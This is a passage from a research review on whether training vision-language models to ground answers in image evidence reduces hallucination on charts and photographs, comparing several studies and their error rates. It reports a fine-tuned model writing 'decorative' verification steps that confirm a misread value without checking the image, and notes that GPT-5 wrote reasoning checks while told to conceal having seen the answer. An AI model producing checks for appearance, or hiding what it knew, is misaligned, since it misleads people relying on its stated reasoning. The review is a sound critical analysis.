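| Test set | Untrained model | Supervised fine-tuning | Chart-RVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| PlotQA | 12% | 8% | 8% |
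| ChartFC | 18% | 14% | 13% |
| EvoChart | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| ChartQAPro | 46% | 41% | 34% |

The training questions came from the first three datasets, and on those Chart-RVR barely improved on supervised fine-tuning. On the two datasets it wasn't trained on, it cut the rate by 7 or 8 points.

This is the best direct evidence that training a model to ground its answers reduces unsupported content in charts, but the measure doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If a model gives 43 for the North bar, the number counts as hallucinated, although it may only be a misreading. If it gives 31, which the table lists for South, the binding error isn't counted. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by replacing misreadings with binding errors.

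Better tables are unlikely to explain the improvement. On four of the five datasets, the untrained model's tables had fewer errors than Chart-RVR's.

Two example cases from EvoChart show how supervised fine-tuning can go wrong. In the first, the fine-tuned model found the right line but read 14% when the value was 21%, then wrote "verification" steps that confirmed 14% without reading the chart again. Sinha and colleagues call such steps decorative. In the second, it chose China as the third-highest line instead of the United States and calculated confidently from that line. Chart-RVR answered both correctly. The cases are selected, so they don't show how often verification fails this way. The first error is a misreading and the second is a binding error, so neither is a clear invention.

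The examples still suggest that a model trained by imitation can learn to write text that resembles a check without learning to examine the image. Chart-FR1's worked examples carry the same risk, because GPT-5 wrote the checks after seeing the reference answer and was instructed not to reveal this.

Using language models to check the reasoning may also miss the problem. When Sinha and colleagues added the reward for similar steps, GPT-4o's average rating of how well each step pointed to evidence rose from 3.4 to 4.3 out of 5 across six benchmarks, but accuracy on the three unfamiliar benchmarks rose by at most 3 points.

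### When only the answer earns a reward

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) studied how training that rewards only correct answers affects the way models answer medical image questions. They compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning, one on text questions and one on questions with images. Each model answered 400 questions, then answered them again with a randomly chosen image in place of the correct one.

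| Model | Correct, right image | Answer changed with wrong image | Visual claim but same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 39.8% | 43% |

The last column is the share of all responses in which the model described something in the image but gave the same answer when the image was swapped. Zafar and colleagues call this hallucinated visual reasoning. That label is too strong for some cases. If the question is whether a liver looks normal, the correct answer may be "yes" for both scans. The difference between 38% and 43% is small for 400 questions.

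On PMC-VQA, one of the four benchmarks, training on images raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the right image, but from 25% to 44% with the wrong one. Much of what the model learned there evidently didn't depend on seeing the right image, although the sample was only 100 questions.

These models weren't trained to cite evidence, so the study doesn't test grounding. It does show what can remain unchanged when training rewards only the answer, which is relevant to Chart-FR1 because its reward depends mostly on the answer.

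### Invented objects in photographs

Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) report the most careful negative result in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*. They trained otherwise identical models with and without two grounding tasks, on three base language models. The tasks were matching descriptions such as "the man on the left" to boxes and writing captions with a box after each object. Together they added about 790,000 examples.

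Geigle and colleagues then had the models describe photographs and measured how many of the objects in the descriptions weren't in the photographs. Training on grounding tasks made little or no difference. Requiring a box for every object in the caption slightly reduced the number of invented objects but made the captions less detailed. In most of the cases the researchers inspected, the requirement didn't stop the model from inventing an object, and the model supplied a box for it.

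They argue that earlier studies found a benefit partly because those studies asked yes-or-no questions about objects, often in photographs from a collection that the models had trained on. In their own results with Llama 3 as the base, the description task raised accuracy from 75.8% to 79.9% on questions about absent objects that often appear in similar scenes, but lowered it from 86.9% to 84.1% when the absent objects were chosen at random. A study that used only one of these tests could therefore report a benefit or a harm, depending on which test it used.

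### Cropping, declining and correcting

A system can also use a separate program to locate the evidence and leave the answering model unchanged. *GroundSight* (Chen, Chen and Hong, 2025) did this for 1,938 questions about photographs from smart glasses. A detector found the object each question was about, the system searched for similar images using the cropped region, and the model answered with the help of the search results.

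| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B alone | 22.2% | 65.8% | 12.0% |
| With cropping and search | 17.8% | 65.4% | 16.9% |
| With a description first, then cropping and search | 25.6% | 70.6% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned to decline, no search | 11.8% | 19.1% | 69.1% |

Cropping and search together lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The baseline had no search, so search may have caused some or all of the drop. In one case, the model correctly answered a question about the filling of a steamed bun on its own, but answered wrongly when the search returned "blood soup". Having the model describe the object first raised accuracy, but it also made the model answer almost every question, so the number of wrong answers rose too.

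By far the largest reduction in wrong answers came from fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" to types of question it usually got wrong. The fine-tuned model gave 71% fewer wrong answers, but also 47% fewer correct ones. This training taught it to decline questions, which doesn't require finding evidence in the image.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, changed the models' calculations while they answered, without training them. Their method compares a model's preference between two answers when it sees the image with its preference when the visual information has been blanked out, and subtracts the second from the first:

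corrected preference = preference with image − preference without it

Suppose a photograph shows a yellow bus, and a positive score means the model is more likely to answer "yellow" than "red". The score is −0.10 with the image and −0.25 without it. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a corrected score of +0.15, so the model now answers correctly. If the score without the image had been positive, the same subtraction could have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

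The correction raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points on questions about colours and other attributes where the blind preference was misleading. Across all attribute questions, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.9 points. On questions about whether two things touch, it lowered accuracy by 5 points for one of the two models tested and 16 for the other. When Zhou and colleagues used separate data to decide when to apply the correction, accuracy on attributes rose by 1.6 to 1.8 points. Reducing a model's reliance on expectation therefore helps only when the expectation is wrong, and in charts from machine-learning papers, a preference for the line labelled "Ours" is often right.

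### Why the results disagree

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. A chart question specifies what the model has to find, and finding the right bar is most of the task. When a model describes a photograph, it also has to select which objects to mention. It can output a bounding box for an absent dog as easily as for a real one, and nothing in the caption requires it to check whether the dog is there.

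The measures also differ. ChartPoint's gains are in accuracy on answerable questions, where reading an axis better is enough to raise the score, while Geigle and colleagues counted mentions of things that weren't in the image. Both sets of results could therefore be right if training with boxes reduces misreadings and binding errors on charts but doesn't reduce invention. ChartQAPro's unanswerable questions could have tested this, but Sinha and colleagues report only a total score for that benchmark.

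Added training data explains some of the most impressive gains. ChartPoint's training raised Qwen2.5-VL's ChartBench score by 4.3 points, about 3 of which came from the boxes. It raised Qwen2-VL's score by 3.7 points, only half of which came from the boxes. Without the intermediate versions, Xu and colleagues would have credited the whole gain to grounding. RefChartQA has no such versions, so it can't separate the effect of grounding from that of added data. More data isn't always enough, though. Geigle and colleagues more than doubled the number of training examples and saw almost no change, perhaps because the new examples were less like the test than RefChartQA's were.

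For a decisive experiment, researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model on the same chart questions, one with boxes and one without, then ask both about data missing from the chart. They would need to count binding errors and over-refusals as well as invented answers. The training set should probably also include unanswerable questions for which the correct response has no box. ChartPoint's current pipeline can't supply these because it generates every question from the data used to plot the chart, so its models train only on questions that have answers.
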